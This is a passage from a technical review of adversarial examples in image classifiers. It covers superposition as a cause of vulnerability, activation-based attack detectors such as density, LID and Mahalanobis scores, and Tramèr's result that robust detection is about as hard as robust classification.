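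The arrangement of the features matters as well as their number. In a comparison that Stevinson and colleagues use, turning the grass direction to (0.71, 0.71) makes it overlap equally with the dog and cat directions. Adding grass then raises both readings by the same amount, so an attacker can't use it to change the choice from dog to cat, even though this arrangement also packs three features into two dimensions.

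Interference can normally stay small because most features are absent from any one image. An attacker can add small amounts of many features at once, just as many small pixel changes can add up in a linear unit. If 400 features each overlap a target feature by 0.05 in size, adding 0.01 of each, with signs that match the overlaps, raises the target's reading by 0.2. With random signs, the typical change is 0.01.

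### Toy models that pack features together

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested the idea in small networks that compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then try to reconstruct it:

x' = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The columns of W are the feature directions, so the off-diagonal entries of WᵀW measure their overlap. If most features are zero in any one input, the hidden layer learns to represent more features than it has dimensions, because representing the extra features lowers the average error more than the occasional interference raises it.

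As the networks Elhage and colleagues studied packed in more features, their vulnerability rose to more than three times that of a network without superposition, closely following the number of features per dimension. The researchers calculated the most damaging perturbation for each output feature from WᵀW and used the worst of these, limited to 10% of the average input's length. They chose this method over FGSM because ordinary gradient attacks worked poorly when most ReLUs were off. The attack increased reconstruction error rather than causing a wrong label, and the researchers were reluctant to speculate about how far superposition explains adversarial examples in real networks.

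Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the test with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks on data of varying sparsity and attacked them with one gradient step after adding a little noise. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, but dipped when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Changing the sparsity also changes the test inputs, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide the effect rather than create it, because sparser inputs leave fewer ReLUs open to attack.

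They also tested the reverse effect. Training on a mixture of original and attacked inputs reduced the number of features per dimension. Of the two networks they examined closely, the one trained this way had about half the average overlap between features. Elhage and colleagues had found a similar effect in a brief test, but they had to train with attacks as large as 80% of the input's length to remove superposition completely.

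Gorton and Lewis's formula for features per dimension mistakenly divides by the number of features instead of the number of dimensions, which Elhage and colleagues use. With 100 fully represented features in 20 dimensions, the printed formula gives 1 instead of 5. Gorton and Lewis's rule that a value above 1 means superposition makes sense only with Elhage and colleagues' formula.

### Predicting the attack from the overlaps

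Stevinson and colleagues used a toy classification problem. Each input contains a block of numbers for every class, and the correct class is the one whose block has the largest sum. A linear network with fewer hidden dimensions than classes compresses the input to h = W_e x and calculates the logits as z = W_d h. They can calculate the true class of an attacked input exactly, so they count an attack only if it changes the network's answer but not the true class.

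To raise the lead of target class t over true class y as much as possible within a limit on Euclidean length, the best perturbation is

δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_t − w_y),

where w_t and w_y are the two classes' rows of W_d. This is the gradient of the lead, which is always the best direction for a linear function under a Euclidean limit. In these trained networks, the directions that write a class's evidence into the hidden layer nearly match the direction that reads it out. The formula therefore changes each class's inputs according to how much that class overlaps with t and y.

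PGD found nearly the same perturbations. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 in 10 and 0.92 with 90 in 30, compared with zero for random directions. But PGD follows gradients, so we would expect close agreement in any linear network, with or without superposition. The similarity shows that overlaps determine the details of the attack once they exist, but it doesn't show that they make the network vulnerable.

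Varying the amount of packing is a better test of that. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, training made the class directions perpendicular, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. With two hidden dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with two classes to 75.8% with four, 31.0% with six and 11.1% with eight. With five dimensions and the same ratios of classes to dimensions, accuracy under attack was 92.0%, 87.2%, 59.0% and 33.5%.

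The toy networks also suggest a reason for transfer. Rotating every feature direction in the hidden layer together leaves all the overlaps unchanged, so two networks whose directions differ only by a rotation have the same best attack. Stevinson and colleagues varied how often the evidence for different classes occurred together:

| Inputs | Similarity of overlaps between networks (6 classes, 2 dimensions) | Attacks that transfer |
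|---|---|---|
| Independent classes | 0.18 | 5% |
| Classes that occur in pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Neighbouring classes that occur together around a circle | 0.92 | 98% |

Stronger correlations left fewer good ways to arrange the directions, so separately trained networks settled on similar ones, and attacks transferred more often.

Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as "a sufficient (though not necessary) condition for adversarial vulnerability". It isn't necessary, because FGSM fooled the logistic regression on 3s and 7s, which has only one output and so didn't need to pack several features together. Superposition was enough to cause errors in the networks they trained, but not every arrangement of features creates them. For example, if three class directions lie 120° apart in two dimensions, each overlap is −0.5 and class j's reading is 1.5a_j − ½(a₁ + a₂ + a₃), where a_j is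 the evidence for class j. The last part is the same for every class, so the class with the most evidence always has the largest reading.

### Image classifiers with a narrow last layer

Stevinson and colleagues then tested image classifiers, mainly 12-layer vision transformers. They inserted a narrow layer, or bottleneck, just before the logits. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, they varied the bottleneck's width from two to ten activations.

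For each successful PGD attack, the change that the perturbation should cause in each class's logit, to first order, was calculated and compared with w_c·(w_t − w_y), the overlap between class c's weights and the direction from the true class y to the target class t. The comparison excluded the true and target classes because the attack's goal already determines how their logits change. In an attack that changed the prediction from truck to car, for example, the perturbation also raised the ship logit and lowered the horse logit, as the overlaps predicted.

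With a budget of 2/255, the correlation between the two sets of numbers averaged 0.89 for a bottleneck of two activations and 0.16 for one of ten. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 activations to 0.34 with 100. The correlation also rose without a bottleneck when stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, confined the transformer's activations to fewer directions. It rose from 0.14 to 0.79 as the number of directions needed to explain 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6.

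Some of this correlation arises because the bottleneck has so few dimensions. If the class vectors are spread evenly around a circle, the correlation is approximately the cosine of the angle between the bottleneck's activation shift and w_t − w_y. Random shifts that favour the target over the true class would therefore give an average correlation of 2/π, or about 0.64. The measured correlation of 0.89 is higher, but 0.64 is a more informative baseline for it than zero.

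A convolutional network gave similar results. In a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.80 with a bottleneck of two activations and 0.33 with ten, while accuracy on unaltered images was at least 94% at every width. On CIFAR-100, the correlation fell from 0.38 to 0.15. These measurements cover only the classification head, not the convolutional layers before it.

Removing most of the overlap at the head didn't make the transformer robust:

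| Bottleneck width (CIFAR-10) | Average overlap between classes | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, PGD at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Stevinson and colleagues use these accuracies to argue that the vulnerability isn't just due to a lack of capacity, because resistance to ordinary corruptions such as blur improved with width while resistance to attacks hardly did. But overlap at the head doesn't seem to be the main cause of the errors either, since average overlap fell by four-fifths and accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 points. Non-robust features or interference in earlier layers could still be responsible.

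Shared overlaps between classes at the head may not explain why attacks transfer between highly accurate classifiers. Networks trained only on CIFAR-10 developed similar overlaps, with classes such as cat and dog close together. But when Stevinson and colleagues started from a transformer already trained on ImageNet, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to 100%, and the classes were almost evenly spaced, in an order that varied from run to run. If attacks transfer between networks like these, there must be another reason.

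### Robustness and superposition in ResNet-18

Gorton and Lewis studied ResNet-18s that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, either ordinarily or against perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 1, 3 or 5. They trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of the four groups of blocks and used the reconstruction error as a proxy for the number of features per dimension, which they couldn't count directly because nobody can list all the features of such a network. They reasoned that densely packed features are harder to separate.

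When limited to the same number of active features (8, 16 or 32), the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately. Gorton and Lewis conclude that adversarial training reduces superposition in a real network. They couldn't test whether changing superposition affects robustness, because they had no way to change it in a ResNet-18.

Gorton and Lewis could think of no other reason for the lower error, but adversarial training might also lower it by confining a layer's activations to fewer directions. An autoencoder would then need fewer features to reconstruct them, however much the network's own features overlapped. If all the activations lay along one line, for example, one or two autoencoder features would be enough. Rescaling the activations, as Gorton and Lewis did, doesn't rule this out. In the weight-decay experiment, confining activations to fewer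 directions seemed to strengthen the effects of interference, so a lower reconstruction error might even accompany more interference.

The paper gives the widths of the ResNet-18's four groups as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048, which are four times too large. Steinberg and Munro's ResNet-18 has the standard 64 to 512 channels, and Stevinson and colleagues also give 512 as the final width. ResNet-50 has a final width of 2,048. This may be only a copying error, but it leaves the size of the autoencoders unclear. With eight features per channel, the last autoencoder would have 4,096 features for a ResNet-18 and 16,384 for a ResNet-50.

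Gorton and Lewis also counted how many autoencoder features were active on original and attacked images, and averaged the counts across 100,000 images of each kind. They don't state the perturbation budgets.

| Layer | Original | FGSM | PGD | FGSM / original | PGD / original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 | 1.28 | 1.12 |
| First group | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 | 1.29 | 1.28 |
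| Second group | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| Third group | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 | 1.03 | 1.39 |
| Fourth group | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 | 1.02 | 2.79 |

FGSM activated more features than usual in the early layers, but the excess had almost vanished by the end of the network. The paper's text describes this excess as roughly stable through the third group, which doesn't match these counts. Under PGD, the excess was greatest in the last group. One possible reason is that much of FGSM's disturbance in early layers has little to do with the wrong label, while PGD keeps adjusting the perturbation to affect the output.

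Gorton and Lewis interpret the jump under PGD as a sign that attacks exploit interference more effectively in deeper layers. But some of the change may reflect a failure to represent attacked images, as with the CLIP autoencoders. Comparing these counts with those for random noise of the same size, and measuring how much the extra features contribute to the target's logit, would help distinguish these explanations.

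### Whether the two accounts compete

Either mechanism can operate without the other. In the two-number example, each feature has its own dimension, but the classifier is still vulnerable because its best evidence is fragile. In Stevinson and colleagues' toy problem, every piece of evidence counts equally towards the label, and attacks succeed only when the network has too few dimensions to keep the classes apart. A real network can have fragile features and store them in overlapping directions.

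Some results fit both accounts. Adversarial training could lower the autoencoders' error by reducing overlap, or by discouraging the network from detecting fragile patterns, which would leave fewer features to store. Gorton and Lewis also use superposition to explain the shifted-label experiment. They suggest that the perturbations activate interfering combinations of features that are useful on ordinary images, so a new network can learn from them.

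If superposition is the main cause of the network's vulnerability, attacks should need much larger perturbations once a layer has enough dimensions to store all its features separately. If fragile patterns are the main cause, the network should remain vulnerable, because those patterns still predict the class. The transformer with a wider bottleneck remained vulnerable, but the experiment widened only one layer, so interference could persist in earlier layers.

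If an attack works through fragile patterns, it should move an image's activations partly towards those of real target-class images, whereas interference should also activate unrelated features, in combinations that real images rarely produce. Interference fits Siddiqui and Breuel's finding that attacked images form separate groups in a ResNet-50's late layers. Nakkiran's attack causes the wrong label without patterns that other networks recognise as the target class. Comparing its activation shifts with those of ordinary PGD, layer by layer in the same ResNet-18, would show how much of PGD's movement towards the target class an attack needs.

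Evidence on superposition in convolutional networks still lacks measurements of how much features overlap at each intermediate layer and how that overlap affects the logits. A direct test would split an FGSM image's activation shift into features, check whether the features that overlap most with the later layers' evidence for the target class change most, and then remove the overlap to see whether the attack still works. The ResNet-50 experiment measures overlaps only between classes at the head, and the ResNet-18 experiment measures reconstruction error and feature counts at several depths, but not overlaps.

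## Whether internal changes can identify an attack

If attacks push a layer's activations into combinations that real images rarely produce, a program called a detector should be able to recognise an attacked image from its activations. The detector doesn't have the original image, so it can't calculate an activation shift or a normalised distance. It can only compare the activations with those of ordinary images, or look for internal inconsistencies such as disagreement between early and late probes.

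Detectors also provide a way to test whether the measured changes in activations are specific to one attack. If a detector trained on FGSM images also recognises other attacks, it relies on something the attacks share. Otherwise, it may have learned only what FGSM does to activations.

Most of the results below are AUCs (areas under the ROC curve). The AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random unattacked one. Guessing gives 50%, and a value far below 50% means the ranking is backwards.

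### Density around the predicted class

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, measured how closely training images surround an image in the last hidden layer. If the network assigns image x to class t, the density is

K(x) = Σ_i exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(x_i)‖² / σ²),

where the sum covers the training images x_i of class t, and σ sets how quickly their influence fades with distance. With σ = 1, a training image at distance 1 adds 0.37 and one at distance 3 adds 0.0001, so only close neighbours matter.

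In a test with BIM on a few handwritten digits, the density for the true class fell at each step while the density for the wrong class rose. The two usually crossed near the step where the label changed. The attacked digits therefore moved towards the wrong class, but Feinman and colleagues expected them to stop short of the region occupied by the class's real members, and so to have a low density.

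They added a second measure, uncertainty, to catch attacked images that end up near the wrong class. It is the variance of the network's outputs over 50 runs, each with a different random set of units switched off. A logistic regression combined the two measures. The unattacked images included some with random noise of the same average length as the perturbations, a control that many of the distance studies lack.

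On CIFAR-10, the combined detector had an AUC of 72.23% for FGSM perturbations with an average length of 2.74 (about 13/255 per pixel). Its AUC for the other attacks ranged from 81.05% to 95.41%. Its AUC for FGSM was higher on MNIST (90.57%) and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers (89.04%). The training data contained every attack used in the test, so these results don't show whether the detector would recognise a new one.

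### Counting dimensions from neighbours

Suppose points are spread evenly over a flat sheet. Doubling the radius of a circle quadruples the number of points inside it, and in m dimensions the number grows by a factor of 2^m. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) reverses this reasoning and infers the dimension from how quickly neighbours accumulate around a point. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, estimated it as

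LID(x) = −[ (1/k) Σ_i log(r_i / r_k) ]⁻¹,

where r_i is the distance from x to its i-th nearest neighbour and the sum covers the k nearest. Neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a LID of 1.7. Neighbours at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give 12.5, because almost all of them appear at once as the radius grows.

Real images of one class should vary in few ways, so their local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) should be low. An attack can change every pixel independently, so it probably moves the image off the region that its class occupies. The image's nearest neighbours may then come from several classes, so Ma and colleagues expected its LID to be higher. They estimated LID at every layer using random batches of 100 ordinary images, then trained a logistic regression on the estimates to detect attacks.

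The AUC for detecting FGSM attacks was 96.89% on MNIST, 82.38% on CIFAR-10 and 97.61% on SVHN. For other attacks on CIFAR-10, it ranged from 82.51% for a version of BIM that stops once the image is misclassified to 99.78% for a version that always takes 50 steps.

The layer-by-layer results give less support to the idea that an attack leaves a trace throughout the network. In a 12-layer CIFAR-10 network under a Carlini-Wagner-type optimisation attack, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) began to separate attacked images from others only in the fully connected layers near the end. The separation was clearest at the softmax probabilities, where it may partly reflect low confidence, since this kind of attack can stop just past the decision boundary.

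### Distance to the nearest class, layer by layer

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured distance relative to how much ordinary activations vary in each direction. At layer ℓ they averaged each channel over all positions to get a vector f_ℓ(x). From the training images they calculated the mean vector μ_{ℓ,c} of each class c and one covariance matrix Σ_ℓ, shared by all classes, which records how the channels vary and vary together around those means. The score is

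M_ℓ(x) = max_c −(f_ℓ(x) − μ_{ℓ,c})ᵀ Σ_ℓ⁻¹ (f_ℓ(x) − μ_{ℓ,c}).

This is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, so a very negative score is suspicious.

Take a layer with two uncorrelated channels whose variances are 4 and 0.01. Let the mean for cats be (5, 1) and the mean for dogs (−5, 1):

| Image | Activations | Ordinary distance to dog mean | Squared Mahalanobis distance to dogs | To cats | Score |
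|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual real dog | (−8, 1) | 3 | 9/4 = 2.25 | 42.25 | −2.25 |
| Attacked cat | (−4, 1.5) | 1.12 | 1/4 + 0.25/0.01 = 25.25 | 45.25 | −25.25 |

The attacked cat is closer to the average dog by ordinary distance, but it has moved five standard deviations in a channel that hardly varies. If dogs follow a bell curve, only about three in a million would lie this far out. The measure is therefore most sensitive to directions in which the data hardly vary, the kind that Tanay and Griffin blamed for vulnerability.

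The detector also changes the image by a small gradient-sign step that raises the image's score, which in practice widened the gap between normal and abnormal images. It then computes a weighted sum of the scores from several layers, Σ_ℓ α_ℓ M_ℓ(x), using weights α_ℓ that a logistic regression learns from attacked and unattacked images.

### Training on FGSM and testing on other attacks

Lee and colleagues compared the three approaches on a 100-layer DenseNet for CIFAR-10. Their density detector used the network's highest class probability in place of the dropout measure. DeepFool, one of the attacks, estimates the nearest decision boundary and steps towards it. In the table, the number before each slash is the AUC, in percent, after training on the attack in question, and the number after it is the AUC after training on FGSM alone:

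| Detector | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density and confidence | 85.96 | 96.80 / 3.10 | 68.05 / 68.34 | 58.72 / 53.21 |
| LID | 98.20 | 99.74 / 94.55 | 85.14 / 70.86 | 80.05 / 71.50 |
| Mahalanobis | 99.94 | 99.78 / 99.51 | 83.41 / 83.42 | 87.31 / 87.95 |

The density detector had an AUC of 3.10% on BIM, meaning it ranked nearly every BIM image as less suspicious than ordinary images. This is probably because FGSM tends to lower the classifier's confidence, while BIM tends to raise it. Feinman and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, 74.7% of FGSM images had higher uncertainty than their originals, compared with only 4.0% of images from a BIM attack that continued well past the first error. A detector trained on FGSM to flag uncertain predictions will therefore rate the BIM images as least suspicious. Ma and colleagues saw the same reversal with dropout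 uncertainty, whose AUC fell from 70.53% on FGSM to 2.65% on 50-step BIM.

The Mahalanobis detector performed almost as well when it trained only on FGSM, so these four attacks share some internal effect. BIM is a weak test of this because it repeats the FGSM step. The FGSM perturbations were also large. Their largest pixel change averaged 0.21 on an unstated scale, which would still be about 13/255 if the pixels had been rescaled to unit variance. The average for Carlini-Wagner was only 0.05, and it was harder to detect. But size can't fully explain how detectable an attack is, because DeepFool averaged 0.30 and was even harder to detect.

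*On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) found that LID was ineffective on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when the attacked images were generated using a different network. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) points out that detectors of this kind have also repeatedly failed against attackers who took them into account.

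The AUCs from 2017 and 2018 therefore measure how well detectors recognised a few fixed attacks, not security. The detectors found a trace of those attacks rather than of misclassification itself, because a trace that came with every wrong label couldn't reverse between FGSM and BIM. A trace of misclassification should also appear when a network mislabels an unaltered image, but Feinman et al. and Ma et al. couldn't test this because they used only images that the network had originally classified correctly.

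### Detectors in 2026

Recent work still shows this dependence on the attack. *Statistical Characterization of Deep Neural Network Intermediate Activations for Adversarial Attacks Detection* (Rezaei, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Bologna, studies wide ResNets with ordinary and adversarial training. Its detector uses a singular value decomposition of each selected layer's weights to rank directions by how strongly the weights stretch them. It then projects an image's activations onto these directions and rejects the image if the "tail energy", the energy in the least-stretched directions, exceeds a threshold.

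Lee and colleagues looked for unusual movement in directions in which the data rarely vary, whereas Rezaei looked in the directions that the weights stretch least. The results again varied with the attack. Rezaei's measure, tail energy, was useful for detecting Auto-PGD, but its values for FAB and Square, two other attacks in AutoAttack, overlapped more with those for clean images. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and Square tries random changes without using gradients. Since Auto-PGD overshoots the decision boundary, tail energy may partly measure the size of the overshoot.

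A detector that reads activations also depends on the network that produces them. Channel 40 may respond to fur in one network and to wheels in another, even if both have the same layer sizes. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) tried to reuse a detector after replacing its classifier. Their detector averages the channels at four depths, converts each result to a vector of 128 numbers, and estimates the probability of an attack from the four vectors and the similarities between them. For a new network, they kept the final part of the detector fixed and trained a new conversion. They also trained a small correction that uses the old network's activations on the same image as a guide.

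They tested transfers between ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 and from ResNet-18 to MobileNetV2, on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10 (another set of labelled photographs). Every attack had a budget of 8/255 and targeted the classifier and the detector together. Average AUCs, in percent, were:

| Attack | Old detector, unchanged | New detector from scratch | GraphRectify |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 26.4 | 83.6 | 83.6 |
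| PGD, 20 steps | 28.7 | 81.0 | 87.4 |
| Similar to Auto-PGD | 31.9 | 87.7 | 91.2 |
| Similar to Carlini-Wagner | 32.6 | 83.5 | 88.5 |
| All | 29.9 | 84.0 | 87.7 |

Vashagh and Razavi-Far attribute the low figures for the unchanged detector to mismatched activations, but that is probably only part of the reason. The attacks also pushed the detector's score towards "clean", which can bring the AUC below 50% by itself. And when the old and new networks had layers of different widths, as with MobileNetV2, the unchanged detector received its input through a random, untrained conversion. The AUC was 14.1% for MobileNetV2, and 44.4% and 31.1% for the two ResNets, which have matching widths.

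The adapted detector's advantage over a new one was modest, and it disappeared for FGSM. With only 1% of the training data, the new detector did better (78.9% against 76.4%). At a fixed threshold, GraphRectify was correct on 70.8% of images. It must run the old network alongside the new one for every image. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested only convolutional networks and a fixed set of attacks, so stronger attacks on the detector might lower these figures.

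### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr proved that robust detection is about as hard as robust classification. A detector is robust on an image x at budget ε if it labels x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects the image. Any such detector can be turned into a classifier that is robust at ε/2.

The classifier receives an image x̂, which an attacker may have moved by up to ε/2 from x. If the detector accepts x̂ and labels it, the classifier returns that label. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label. The search must succeed, because x is within range and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector's label for it must be correct.

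Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender transmits every bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but can correct only one.

The theorem gives a way to check published claims. A detector that handles 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at 8/255 implies a classifier with 90% accuracy under attack at 4/255, when the best known classifier without extra training data reached about 79%. Tramèr applied this check to 14 detectors. To estimate the accuracy each one implied, he typically started at 100% and subtracted the classifier's error rate, the rate of false alarms and the rate of missed attacks. For 12 of the 14, the result was beyond the best known classifiers. They include all three of the early detectors above:

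| Detector | Dataset | Budget | Implied accuracy under attack at half the budget | Leading classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Length 2.7 | At least 43% | 36% |
| Ma and colleagues | MNIST | Length 4.2 | At least 99% | 72% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 per pixel | At least 81% | 59% |

These implied accuracies are based on the assumption that the attacks in each paper are the worst possible within the budget. Most of the papers tested only fixed attacks, which is the most likely reason their results look too good.

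The classifier in the proof isn't practical because it must search every image within ε/2 for one that a deep network accepts, which is an intractable optimisation problem. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a fast, robust detector where no equally fast robust classifier exists. Tramèr argues that such a detector would still be surprising, because robust classifiers seem to be limited more by a lack of data than by a lack of computing power. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can already reach 100% accuracy on attacked training images, and the proof's construction needs no data beyond the detector's training data. This argument is based on experience with current methods and isn't part of the proof.

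The reduction also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be converted into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting every image that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2. Checking for such neighbours again requires an exhaustive search, and the detector may also reject some unaltered images.

The theorem applies only to detectors that withstand every perturbation within the budget. The Mahalanobis detector recognised nearly all FGSM images, but this implies nothing about robust classification, because FGSM produces just one of the many perturbations an attacker could choose.
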